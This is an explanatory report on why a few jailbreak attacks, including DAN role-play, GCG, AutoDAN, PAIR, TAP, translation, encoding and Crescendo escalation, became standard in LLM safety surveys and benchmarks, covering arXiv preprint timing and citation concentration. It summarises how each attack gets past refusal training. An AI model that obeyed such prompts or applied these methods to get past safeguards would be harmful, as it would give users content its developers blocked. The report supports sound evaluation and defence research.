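# How surveys and benchmarks decide which jailbreak attacks become standard threat models

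## Jailbreaks, threat models and what makes an attack standard

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write things their developers do not want them to, such as fraudulent emails and instructions for making weapons. Developers therefore train the models to refuse such requests, and often add filters that check the models' inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these safeguards. Users were already trading hand-written jailbreaks in 2022, and researchers have since described hundreds of ways to produce them.

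Only a few of those attacks recur in tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) compares seven models and still introduces the field through hand-written prompts and three automated attacks from 2023. Whether the familiar attacks deserve that position matters in practice, because a developer who shows that a model resists them has shown rather little about how it handles less common ones.

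The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's user, so the definition excludes attacks in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads.

There is also a formal version. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote the attacker's task as a search problem:

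find a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True

Here *G* is the harmful goal, LLM(*P*) is the model's response to the prompt, and the judge decides whether the response serves the goal. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a human. In *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the response with the original harmful request and never receives the jailbreak prompt, because the rewriting may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

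### What a threat model specifies

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a defence works has no definite meaning, since almost any defence works against a weak enough attacker. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in the security field), Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker by goal, knowledge, permitted number of queries, number of conversational turns, need for stealth, and budget of money and computing time.

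Attackers with more access to a model usually know more about it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like an ordinary customer. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers learned in training). A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, see the probabilities the model assigned to each word. White-box attacks can also threaten models whose parameters are private. NIST notes that an attacker can develop an input on an open model and then try it on a closed one, where it sometimes works too.

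The number of attempts gets less attention than it should. If a prompt succeeds one time in a hundred and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*k*, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. The same model can therefore look nearly safe or mostly unsafe depending on how many times the attacker tries. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations leave each attack with its original search settings, which gives the attacks unequal budgets. One part of the JailbreakBench leaderboard, for an early open model behind a filter, listed average query counts of 25, 2,205 and 12.8 million for three attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) addresses this by giving all attacks of the same type the same number of queries.

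A threat model also has to specify what it excludes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, assumes an attacker who sends one text prompt to a black-box system and reads one reply. It excludes longer conversations, images, altered training data and privileged access. Xu and colleagues allow several turns and white-box access, but exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. Both choices are reasonable, but a system could pass the MLCommons test and still answer a harmful question that a user builds up to over ten messages.

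### Attack mechanisms and hazard categories

Jailbreak tests can vary both the content the attacker seeks and the method used to get past the safeguards. The content, such as help with fraud or a chemical weapon, belongs to a hazard category, while the method, such as role-play or encoding, is the attack mechanism. Maple and colleagues treat the two as independent dimensions because one mechanism can serve every hazard and many mechanisms can serve the same hazard. They reserve "risk" for the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. NIST also classifies jailbreak techniques without reference to the kind of misuse, because the techniques are largely common to all kinds.

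HarmBench, a benchmark from February 2024, covers a wide range of hazards, with 510 harmful behaviours in categories that run from cybercrime to misinformation. Its coverage of attack mechanisms depends on a separate list of attacks, so a claim of breadth based on the behaviours applies only to hazards.

### The attacks that recur

In hand-written role-play prompts, the attacker asks the model to adopt a persona that ignores its usual rules, the best known being "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Translation attacks put the request into a less common language, in which the model had less safety training. Encoding attacks put it into a cipher or another notation that the model can still read. Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several turns. Most papers call it Crescendo, after one attack of this kind.

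The other recurring attacks automate the search for a prompt:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the output, to find a string of text that makes compliance more likely when it follows a harmful request.
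- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates existing jailbreak prompts and keeps the most successful, to produce prompts that remain readable.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by exploring several rewrites at once and dropping the unpromising ones.

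Some of these attacks are closely related. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that TAP with a single branch and no pruning of off-topic prompts is PAIR, so a test that includes both is less varied than its number of attacks implies. There are also two different attacks called AutoDAN. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that relies on gradients. Benchmarks and defence papers usually mean the other, which is by Liu and colleagues and uses a genetic algorithm.

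NIST draws on earlier research by Wei and colleagues for two broad explanations of why the hand-written methods work. Role-play brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Ciphers and rare languages work because the model can understand them but its safety training did not cover them.

### Surveys, benchmarks and the attack success rate

A survey collects papers and sorts them into a taxonomy. Yi and colleagues divide attacks first into white-box and black-box, then into smaller classes such as gradient-based attacks and prompt rewriting. Xu and colleagues sort 34 attacks into seven types by their main mechanism. Readers learn from a survey which attacks exist and, less explicitly, which ones its writers thought worth listing.

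A benchmark is a test that different people can run in the same way. A jailbreak benchmark normally supplies a fixed set of harmful requests, a judge and model settings, and often working attack code. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Each method turned the harmful behaviours into test prompts, the models answered, and a classifier marked the answers.

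The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. For a given behaviour *y*, attack *g* and model *f*, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *N* test prompts that the attack produced, and the classifier *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 30 of 100 prompts succeed, the ASR is 30%. The formula looks innocent, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare ASRs that measure different things.

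### Four tests of a standard attack

An attack is standard to the extent that surveys list it, benchmarks implement it, defence papers use it as a baseline (a fixed point of comparison), and developers report it in their safety documents. These uses are observable, so the label depends less on which attacks an author happens to have heard of. An attack may meet these criteria unevenly, for example by appearing in every survey but in hardly any defence papers.

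The table below applies the survey and benchmark tests to eight recurring attacks. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists all eight and is the source for the years, access requirements and code. The last column is based on the list of methods that Mazeika and colleagues ran.

| Attack | Year listed | Access needed | Public code | In HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (DAN) | 2024 | Black-box | Yes | Yes, among "human jailbreaks" |
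| GCG | 2023 | White-box | Yes | Yes |
| AutoDAN | 2023 | White-box | Yes | Yes |
| PAIR | 2023 | Black-box | Yes | Yes |
| TAP | 2023 | Black-box | Yes | Yes |
| Translation (MultiJail) | 2023 | Black-box | Yes | No |
| Encoding (CipherChat) | 2023 | Black-box | Yes | No |
| Escalation (Crescendo) | 2024 | Black-box | No | No |

The dates are those of the papers, and role-play prompts circulated well before the paper that the survey cites. The JailbreakBench leaderboard dates a persona prompt called AIM to March 2023. Crescendo probably came too late for a benchmark released in February 2024. Timing does not explain the omission of translation and encoding, which already had papers and code in 2023.

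Recent defence papers use attacks from the upper half of the table. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests its method against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the same three and TAP, among others. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) also uses AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. These are only a few of many papers, so they show that the old attacks are still used but not how widely.

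The idea of a standard attack is hardest to apply to developers' documents. Chao and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among those who started using JailbreakBench materials within two months of its first release in 2024. This shows that a developer used the benchmark, but not which attacks it ran. A safety document that gives only a total score for "jailbreaks" also leaves out which attacks were run.

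### From preprint to safety claim

An attack usually enters the literature as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Other researchers cite it, and surveys include it in their taxonomies. Benchmark builders turn it into code that others can run, a step that *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) largely automates by compiling attack papers into working modules. People who propose a defence then pick some of the available attacks and report how many the defence stops. Finally, a developer uses these results to support a safety assurance claim, an evidence-backed statement that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each step discards some attacks, and people at the next step mostly choose from those that remain. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) is unusually frank about how it chose its baselines. It used three attacks that had open code and ranked high in HarmBench, and it dropped TAP for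 lack of computing power.

One explanation for why some attacks survive this process is that they are the most dangerous. On this view, researchers try many attacks and drop the weak ones, and defenders sensibly concentrate on the rest. Some evidence supports this. Mazeika and colleagues found GCG the most effective attack on the more robust models of its day, such as Meta's Llama 2. Xu and colleagues attribute the dominance of three types of attack, including the types that GCG and PAIR belong to, to a mixture of effectiveness, generality and ease of execution, but they did not test this interpretation.

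The rival explanation is that the standard attacks were early, visible and easy to run. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, write that widely publicised styles of jailbreak dominate the collections used for testing, and that many benchmarks give no principled reason for including one attack and omitting another. Hong and colleagues likewise complain that most resources over-represent early, single-turn prompts in the style of DAN. GCG was slow, taking about 20 minutes to produce a single test prompt on a small model, but others could download its code. Public code cannot fully explain which attacks became standard, however, because 28 of the 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' table have it (unless Xu and colleagues favoured such attacks when they chose what to list).

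The two explanations also overlap, which makes them hard to test. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early draft of a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. According to Quartz, its four axes are the capability an attacker gains, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The last two are close to "easy to run" and "visible". Other things being equal, an attack is more dangerous if anyone can find and use it.

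The explanations predict different outcomes when a later or less well-known attack does more damage under the same conditions. If attacks become standard because they are dangerous, such an attack should replace the older ones in benchmarks and defence papers within a reasonable time. If they become standard because they are visible, the 2023 attacks should stay in use even after stronger ones appear, and an attack's date and its inclusion in an early benchmark should predict its use better than its measured strength does.

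## What publishing first on arXiv does to an attack's chances

Most jailbreak papers first appear on arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post work without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. arXiv's moderators check that a paper fits its subject area and would interest professional researchers, but they do not review the research or check whether the attack works. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the role, gives a typical day's work as ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderators do nothing and it goes up.

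arXiv also publishes papers quickly. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted on a Tuesday morning, US Eastern time, normally becomes public that evening. Its identifier includes the month of first announcement, which arXiv will not back-date. Authors therefore get a public date within days, which is useful when several groups are working on the same idea.

### Adoption before formal publication

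The table compares the month in which four standard attacks and HarmBench reached arXiv with the month of the conference that published them.

| Work | First preprint | Formal publication | Adopted by a benchmark before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | July 2023 | None known | Yes, HarmBench (February 2024) |
| AutoDAN | October 2023 | May 2024 (ICLR) | Yes, HarmBench (February 2024) |
| PAIR | October 2023 | April 2025 (SaTML) | Yes, HarmBench (February 2024) |
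| TAP | December 2023 | December 2024 (NeurIPS) | Yes, HarmBench (February 2024) |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | July 2024 (ICML) | Yes, JailbreakBench (March 2024) |

PAIR had been in HarmBench for 14 months when its conference version came out, and GCG became perhaps the best-known attack in the field without a conference version. AutoDAN, however, had already passed review when HarmBench appeared, since ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024. JailbreakBench includes some harmful requests taken from HarmBench when HarmBench was only a month old.

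If the GCG, PAIR and TAP papers had stayed private until a conference published them, HarmBench could not have included those attacks. Early posting was therefore close to a requirement for inclusion, but it does not explain why HarmBench included these attacks and not others, because the others were public too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, listed 21 attack papers and tested nine of the attacks, including all four in the table. They chose attacks that were popular and had source code available. They tested none of the three attacks they had filed under "training gaps", two of which use languages that are scarce in training data.

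### Whether preprints gain citations

Early posting might also help an attack more gradually, by attracting citations. Researchers have studied this effect for about twenty years, mostly in fields far from AI safety. The main difficulty is still telling whether papers with preprints collect more citations because readers see them sooner or because authors choose their better papers to post early. Early posting would bring an attack more citations only if the first explanation is true.

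The most relevant evidence comes from Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*. They took 4,392 papers that leading computer science conferences published between 2007 and 2016. All of the papers were on arXiv, but some authors had posted before acceptance and others after it. The study modelled the number of citations *y* in the calendar year after the conference as

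E[*y* | **x**] = exp(*w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where the *x*ᵢ are features of the paper and the *w*ᵢ are weights that the model learns from the data. One feature records whether the authors posted before acceptance. (Exact acceptance dates were often missing, so the cut-off was 28 days after the submission deadline.) Its weight came out at 0.503. Because of the exponential, this multiplies expected citations by exp(0.503), or about 1.65, so early posting went with 65% more citations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 94%.

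The model also accounts for the conference, the standing of the best-known author and how long the paper had been on arXiv. It does not measure the paper's quality, and Feldman and colleagues say their result is not causal.

In the same model, papers whose best-known author was in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it, had nearly three times the expected citations of papers in the bottom tenth. That gap is bigger than the one between early and late posting. The weight for time on arXiv was small and not clearly different from zero. It should have been positive if papers gained simply from being available for longer. But papers posted before acceptance have nearly always been online for longer as well, so the model may not have separated the effect of early posting from the effect of time online.

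*The Citation Impact of Digital Preprint Archives for Solar Physics Papers* addresses the selection problem directly by examining a volume of conference proceedings, on the theory that authors would not bother to pick out their best work from papers that are rarely cited. Of the 170 papers in the volume, the 20 on arXiv had 13 citations in total and the other 150 had 36. The posted papers therefore had 2.7 times as many citations per paper, close to the 2.6 for articles in a regular journal. But this result rests on 13 citations, and someone still chose which 20 papers to post. Moed's study of condensed matter physics, as summarised by Feldman and colleagues, found that readers saw posted papers earlier and that there was also a strong bias towards better papers.

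Results from biology and medicine are mixed. Fu and Hughey (2019), in *Releasing a preprint is associated with more attention and citations*, compared articles within the same journals and found that those with a preprint on bioRxiv, biology's counterpart to arXiv, were cited more. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* gives their estimate as 1.36 times as many citations, and cites another team's estimate of 1.56. *Altmetric Attention Scores and Citations of Published Research With or Without Preprints* covered 5,739 articles in 25 high-impact journals and found no significant difference. But only 425 of those articles had preprints, and the typical difference still favoured them, so this is weak evidence that preprints have no effect. In quantitative biology, *Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints* (2014) found that articles with preprints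 got their first citation 30 days sooner in one journal and no sooner in another.

Preprints could also help by influencing reviewers. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that early posting may slightly raise the chance of acceptance. The effect did not differ significantly between well-known and little-known authors. To adjust for quality, they used later citations as a "negative outcome control", normally an outcome that the treatment does not affect. Their estimate may therefore be unreliable if early posting raises citations.

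Posting early probably brings some extra citations, though probably fewer than the raw figures suggest. Even a small head start could matter a good deal for a jailbreak, whereas thirty days makes little difference to a biology article that people will cite for a decade. TAP reached arXiv only two months before HarmBench, so an equally good attack posted three months after TAP would have missed the benchmark's first release.

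### Attacks that circulate before any paper

Hand-written jailbreaks mostly spread online without first appearing in a paper. Users were sharing DAN, a ChatGPT jailbreak, on Reddit by December 2022 and kept rewriting it as OpenAI blocked earlier versions. Websites also collected such prompts. A survey that dates attacks by their papers can therefore place DAN as late as 2024.

Academics who write up these prompts tend to turn them into a dataset. In 2023, one team gathered 78 of them from a site where users posted jailbreaks. Xu, Liu and colleagues then ran "77 templates" from that collection as a single attack and credited it to the team that had collected them. They treated encoding tricks similarly, listing them under "Jailbroken", the name of an academic paper that analysed 29 kinds of prompt.

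The original writers lose credit this way, and later readers don't learn the dates. For a threat model, the more serious loss is the record of how users rewrote the prompt. People who used DAN changed it when it stopped working. A benchmark that stores one version of the prompt can measure whether a model resists that version, but an attacker who edits the prompt after each refusal is a stronger opponent.

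There is some evidence that the practitioners' prompts deserved more attention than they got. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested their nine attacks on two small open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found template-based attacks more effective than gradient-based white-box attacks such as GCG. This weakens the idea that GCG became standard on strength alone. However, comparing ASRs may have overstated the templates' effectiveness, because if one success per question was enough, a set of 77 templates had 77 chances at each question.

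An attack that nobody writes up has even worse chances. It has no title to cite and no date of its own, and someone compiling a survey by searching for papers will not find it.

### More papers than anyone can read

Within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, researchers had published over 250,000 papers on language models, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. These counts, which Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) got from the research search engine Semantic Scholar for *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, are probably too high. The same team's search for papers on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the subject only in passing.

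The team gave up on the search and took its comparison papers from four lists of safety literature that volunteers maintain on GitHub. Those lists yielded 246 papers on jailbreaks, not counting surveys and benchmarks. If professional researchers in the field resort to reading lists, other people presumably do too, and then being on arXiv helps an attack much less than being on a list. Each new preprint also makes it harder for the next one to get noticed, which favours attacks that people already know.

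### arXiv's new limits on surveys and submissions

arXiv has had trouble with the volume as well. In *Attention Authors* (2025), posted on 31 October 2025, it announced that its computer science section would consider survey articles and position papers (essays that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. As 404 Media reported, arXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and described the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

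arXiv restricted submissions further in 2026. In January, it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-generated papers. From 1 October, it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to do about papers written with AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, noted that rejected papers count towards it, but also that submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in those two years.

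Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360, which is slow by recent standards. One month is too little to tell whether the cap contributed to the slower growth.

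There are no figures for jailbreak papers in particular, so the effects on them have to be inferred. The survey rule probably matters more than the cap. Peer review can take a year, so a survey that has to wait for it can be a year out of date when it appears. Meanwhile, newcomers to the field will keep finding surveys posted before the rule, with their lists of 2023 attacks. But the rule should also keep out many surveys that merely copy earlier lists, which is one way familiar attacks get repeated. It may also change what surveys contain. Xu, Liu and colleagues call their work a survey, but it includes new experiments, and moderators might well treat a paper like that as ordinary research. Authors who want to publish quickly therefore have a reason to add experiments, and attacks with working code are the easiest to run.

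arXiv's submission cap should have little effect on most attack papers. Few people submit more than two papers a month, and the limit applies to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Large laboratories will hardly notice it, but an independent researcher who finds several jailbreaks in a month has nobody to take turns with, and may have to combine them in one paper or publish some elsewhere.

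Delay could matter more. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can wait "days or weeks" because moderators are busy with bad ones. If the cap frees moderators' time, new attacks will reach readers sooner. If it does not, time in the moderation queue could determine which of two teams with the same idea was first.

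## How citations concentrate on a few attacks

A head start of a few weeks could matter for years if researchers tend to test the attacks that earlier papers used rather than choosing purely on merit, because each use then makes the next one more likely. Sociologists of science have studied this tendency since the 1960s and call it cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

Papers on language model security mention a few attacks far more often than the rest. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract named attacks from 932 arXiv papers in this field, dating from early 2023 to early 2026. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, about half of them jailbreaks in the narrow sense. GCG appeared in 376 papers and AutoDAN in 259. If each attack is counted once per paper, these two account for about a tenth of all 6,366 mentions, while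 the average attack has two or three.

Papers continued to name GCG after 2023 and 2024, when the attacks were new. Only 239 of the papers that mention any attack came out before 2025, so at least 137 of the papers that name GCG are from 2025 or 2026.

These are counts of mentions, so a paper that names GCG in its introduction is counted even if it never runs the attack. The extraction also favoured famous attacks. When an expert checked 13 papers by hand, the language model had found 76 of their 85 attacks. The nine it missed were all lesser known, though some were described as fully as GCG in the same paragraph. Correcting for this would lower GCG's share only slightly.

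### Pólya's urn

Concentration alone does not show that early luck caused it, since the best attack should also get the most attention. An urn model used by George Pólya shows how much concentration luck alone could produce. The urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

Here each ball is a past use of an attack, and each draw is a new paper choosing an attack as its baseline. If attack A has *a* uses so far and attack B has *b*, then

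P(next paper picks A) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This holds even if researchers don't count past uses, as long as each of them picks an earlier experiment at random and copies its attack.

Suppose attack A has three uses and attack B has one. The next paper picks A with a probability of 75%. If it does, A's share rises to 4/5, or 80%. If it picks B instead, A's share falls to 3/5, or 60%. A's expected share after that paper is therefore 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, which is where it started. The same calculation works at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 75%.

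In any single history, though, the share wanders for a while and then settles somewhere else. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard result: the share always converges, but the value it converges to is itself random and follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is

√( *ab* / [(*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)] )

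| Uses of A and B at the start | Expected long-run share of A | Standard deviation | Chance that B ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points | 1 in 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 19 points | 1 in 8 |
| 30 and 10 | 75% | 7 points | about 1 in 1,900 |

Attack A has the same expected share of future uses whether it leads attack B by 3 uses to 1 or by 30 to 10, but a single paper that picks B lowers that share by 15 percentage points in the first case and by less than two in the second. Early accidents, such as code crashing before a deadline or a co-author happening to know only one of the attacks, therefore matter most, and their effects last. After forty uses, the order of the two attacks is nearly fixed.

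If each attack starts with one use, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In half of all runs, one attack ends up with more than three quarters of the uses, even though nothing in the model makes it better. Economists call this "lock-in".

### What merit can do against a head start

Real attacks differ in quality. The model can include this by making the chance of picking an attack proportional to its past uses multiplied by its attractiveness. If A again starts with 30 uses and B with 10, but B is 20% more attractive, B will eventually account for nearly all the uses.

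In this version B's uses grow, on average, roughly as a power of A's:

*B*/10 = (*A*/30)^1.2

Setting *A* equal to *B* gives *A* = 30 × 3⁵ = 7,290. B catches up only after 7,290 uses each, or about 14,600 in total, which is far more than jailbreak papers are likely to include while either attack still matters. If B is twice as attractive, the exponent is 2 and B catches up at 90 uses each. A head start can therefore keep an attack ahead of a slightly better rival more or less indefinitely, but not ahead of a much better one.

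A small change in researchers' habits would also change the result. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, as if every paper that tested one attack also tested its rival a little. Pemantle shows that each colour's share then always approaches one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. This can take a very long time. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the total number of balls has to grow about 32-fold before the expected gap between the two shares halves.

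The urn model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that most papers test several attacks. In its pure form, it also can't account for new attacks, because an attack with no previous uses has no chance of being drawn.

### First movers in other fields

Simon's model is a rich-get-richer model that includes newcomers. With probability ρ, each new citation goes to a paper that had none. Otherwise, it goes to an already cited paper, with a probability proportional to the citations that paper has. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) shows that, under this model, the first paper in a field should have about 1/ρ times as many citations as the trend among later papers implies. The test case was research on "scale-free networks", in which a few nodes have most of the links. The founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend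 among 692 later papers implied, and the model predicted about 9.5.

That is very close, but it is only one field with one founding paper, and that paper may have earned part of its lead on merit. The model also assumes that a field starts from a single paper. Jailbreak research did not, since users were already sharing prompts before academics began studying them, although research on automated attacks may come closer.

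In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) reached a similar conclusion using models of citation. The models predict that the first papers in a field will receive citations at a far higher rate than later ones, "essentially regardless of content", and keep that advantage permanently. Newman compared the predicted size of the effect with data from several fields. He also noted that Adamic and Huberman had looked for a first-mover effect on the web and found none, so the oldest item does not always become the most popular, even where popular items grow faster.

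*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) provides better evidence that timing matters. It compares pairs of similar papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and the earlier paper in a pair tended to have more citations. Comparing similar papers removes much of the effect of subject matter, though the earlier paper could still be better.

### Which safety benchmarks get cited

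In AI safety, the closest evidence is about benchmarks, not attacks. Chu and colleagues collected every benchmark they could find on jailbreaks (12), hallucination (13) and prompt injection (6), in which added text misleads a model into following the wrong instructions. All were released between ChatGPT's launch and 1 November 2024. They compared these 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics. Nobody records which benchmarks researchers run, so the study's main measure was citation density, the number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

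Citation density rose with the h-index of a benchmark's best-known author. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. With only 31 benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.85, but even 0.5 would be substantial.

The team also spent over 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code. Two doctoral researchers worked separately and gave up on code that still didn't run after four hours. 39% of the benchmarks, including four of the 12 on jailbreaks, had code that ran without changes. Benchmarks with code that ran had a higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.004), but the tests found no significant difference between benchmarks with code that ran and those with broken code.

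Standard measures of code quality, such as automated scores for style and maintainability, did not correlate significantly with citations. Researchers seem to want code that works and to care little about how well it is written. Working code is also a plausible reason for choosing one attack over another.

Benchmarks did not receive significantly more citations than other papers (p = 0.309). They averaged 31 citations, compared with 48 for the other papers, although among jailbreak papers the benchmarks had the higher citation density. Benchmarks also received significantly more stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Citations may therefore understate how much people use benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about every result here that relies on citations.

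Formal publication didn't make a significant difference either (p = 0.072), which fits GCG's success as a preprint, but a test on 31 papers could easily miss a real effect.

The correlation with author prominence has at least two possible explanations. Well-known researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say that they cannot separate these explanations. In their regression with eight factors, the best-known author's h-index had a strongly positive coefficient, while the highest citation count among the authors had a strongly negative one. Since these measure nearly the same thing, the opposite signs mostly show that 31 benchmarks are too few for such a model, as the team acknowledges. Reverse causation is less of a concern because one popular benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one.

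All 31 benchmarks also appear on the four curated GitHub lists from which the team took its comparison papers. The study therefore compares only work that had already gained some visibility, and cannot explain why other work never did. Its findings also may not apply to attacks, because a defence paper can use just one benchmark but usually tests several attacks, which leaves more room for a less familiar one.

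### How to trace a citation cascade

None of this shows a citation cascade, in which later authors cite a work because earlier authors did. Finding that out requires reading the citations, as Greenberg (2009) did for a medical claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it damages those fibres.

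Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. Greenberg then copied out every statement about the claim with its citations, marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and labeled each paper by whether it contained original data. The resulting network had 675 citations, all about that one claim. An ordinary citation network would have included every reference in every paper, so it could not have shown why people believed the claim.

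Ten papers in the network had original data on the claim. Four papers from one laboratory supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to original data. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6%. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of the 35 patients they examined. Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supporting papers, so the laboratory's reputation cannot explain the difference in citations.

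The claim spread mainly through papers without data. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. Of about 220,000 supportive paths, 63% ran through a single review article and 95% through four reviews by one research group. Greenberg calls this "amplification". Some authors also cited another paper's hypothesis as fact, one of several practices that Greenberg calls "invention".

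Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, because paths multiply quickly in any growing network. A new citation to a paper adds a path for every chain that already leads on from it. Greenberg also simulated a literature in which every supportive statement acknowledged the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" on a standard network measure. This shows that the neglect was enough to keep them obscure, but the result was largely to be expected because the simulation added citations to them.

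Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and a single claim cannot show how common such cascades are. The method also depends on judging what each sentence means, and a colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

Choosing a baseline differs from making a medical claim. A researcher who tests a defence against GCG because other researchers did has said nothing false, and the shared baseline makes the results easier to compare with earlier ones. The nearest equivalent to Greenberg's neglected papers would be work showing that a standard attack no longer succeeds, or that an obscure one does better. If defence papers ignored such work and kept citing the original attack, that would be a harmful cascade.

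### The missing study of jailbreak attacks

No citation-network study of individual jailbreak attacks appears to exist, but two papers come fairly close. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) analysed 410 publications, mostly by mapping which keywords occur together. This shows that jailbreaks became a central theme after 2023 but not which attacks researchers used. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 28 attacks and 12 defences and drew graphs in which an arrow means that one method improves on another. The graphs show how methods developed from earlier ones, but an attack can lead to many later methods and still rarely serve as a baseline.

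To answer the question, a study would need a record of which attacks each paper ran. Iyer and colleagues have released their 6,366 mentions along with the source papers, which is a good place to start. But their collection comes from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities, and papers that only propose defences fall outside its stated scope, so the study would have to collect those separately. The collection is also missing attack papers. When Iyer and colleagues checked it against another survey's references, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers it should have.

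Researchers studying these citations should also identify each attack by the paper it comes from, because GCG appears under 29 names and two different attacks are called AutoDAN.

The study should count each time a paper used an attack as a baseline, meaning that it ran the attack and reported a result. Citations are too imprecise a measure, since Iyer and colleagues report, drawing on earlier work, that 58% of citations in computer science mention a paper without really discussing it. For each use, the study should also record the reason the authors gave and any earlier paper they said they were following. The links between these papers would form the equivalent of Greenberg's network and show how many choices trace back to the same few papers.

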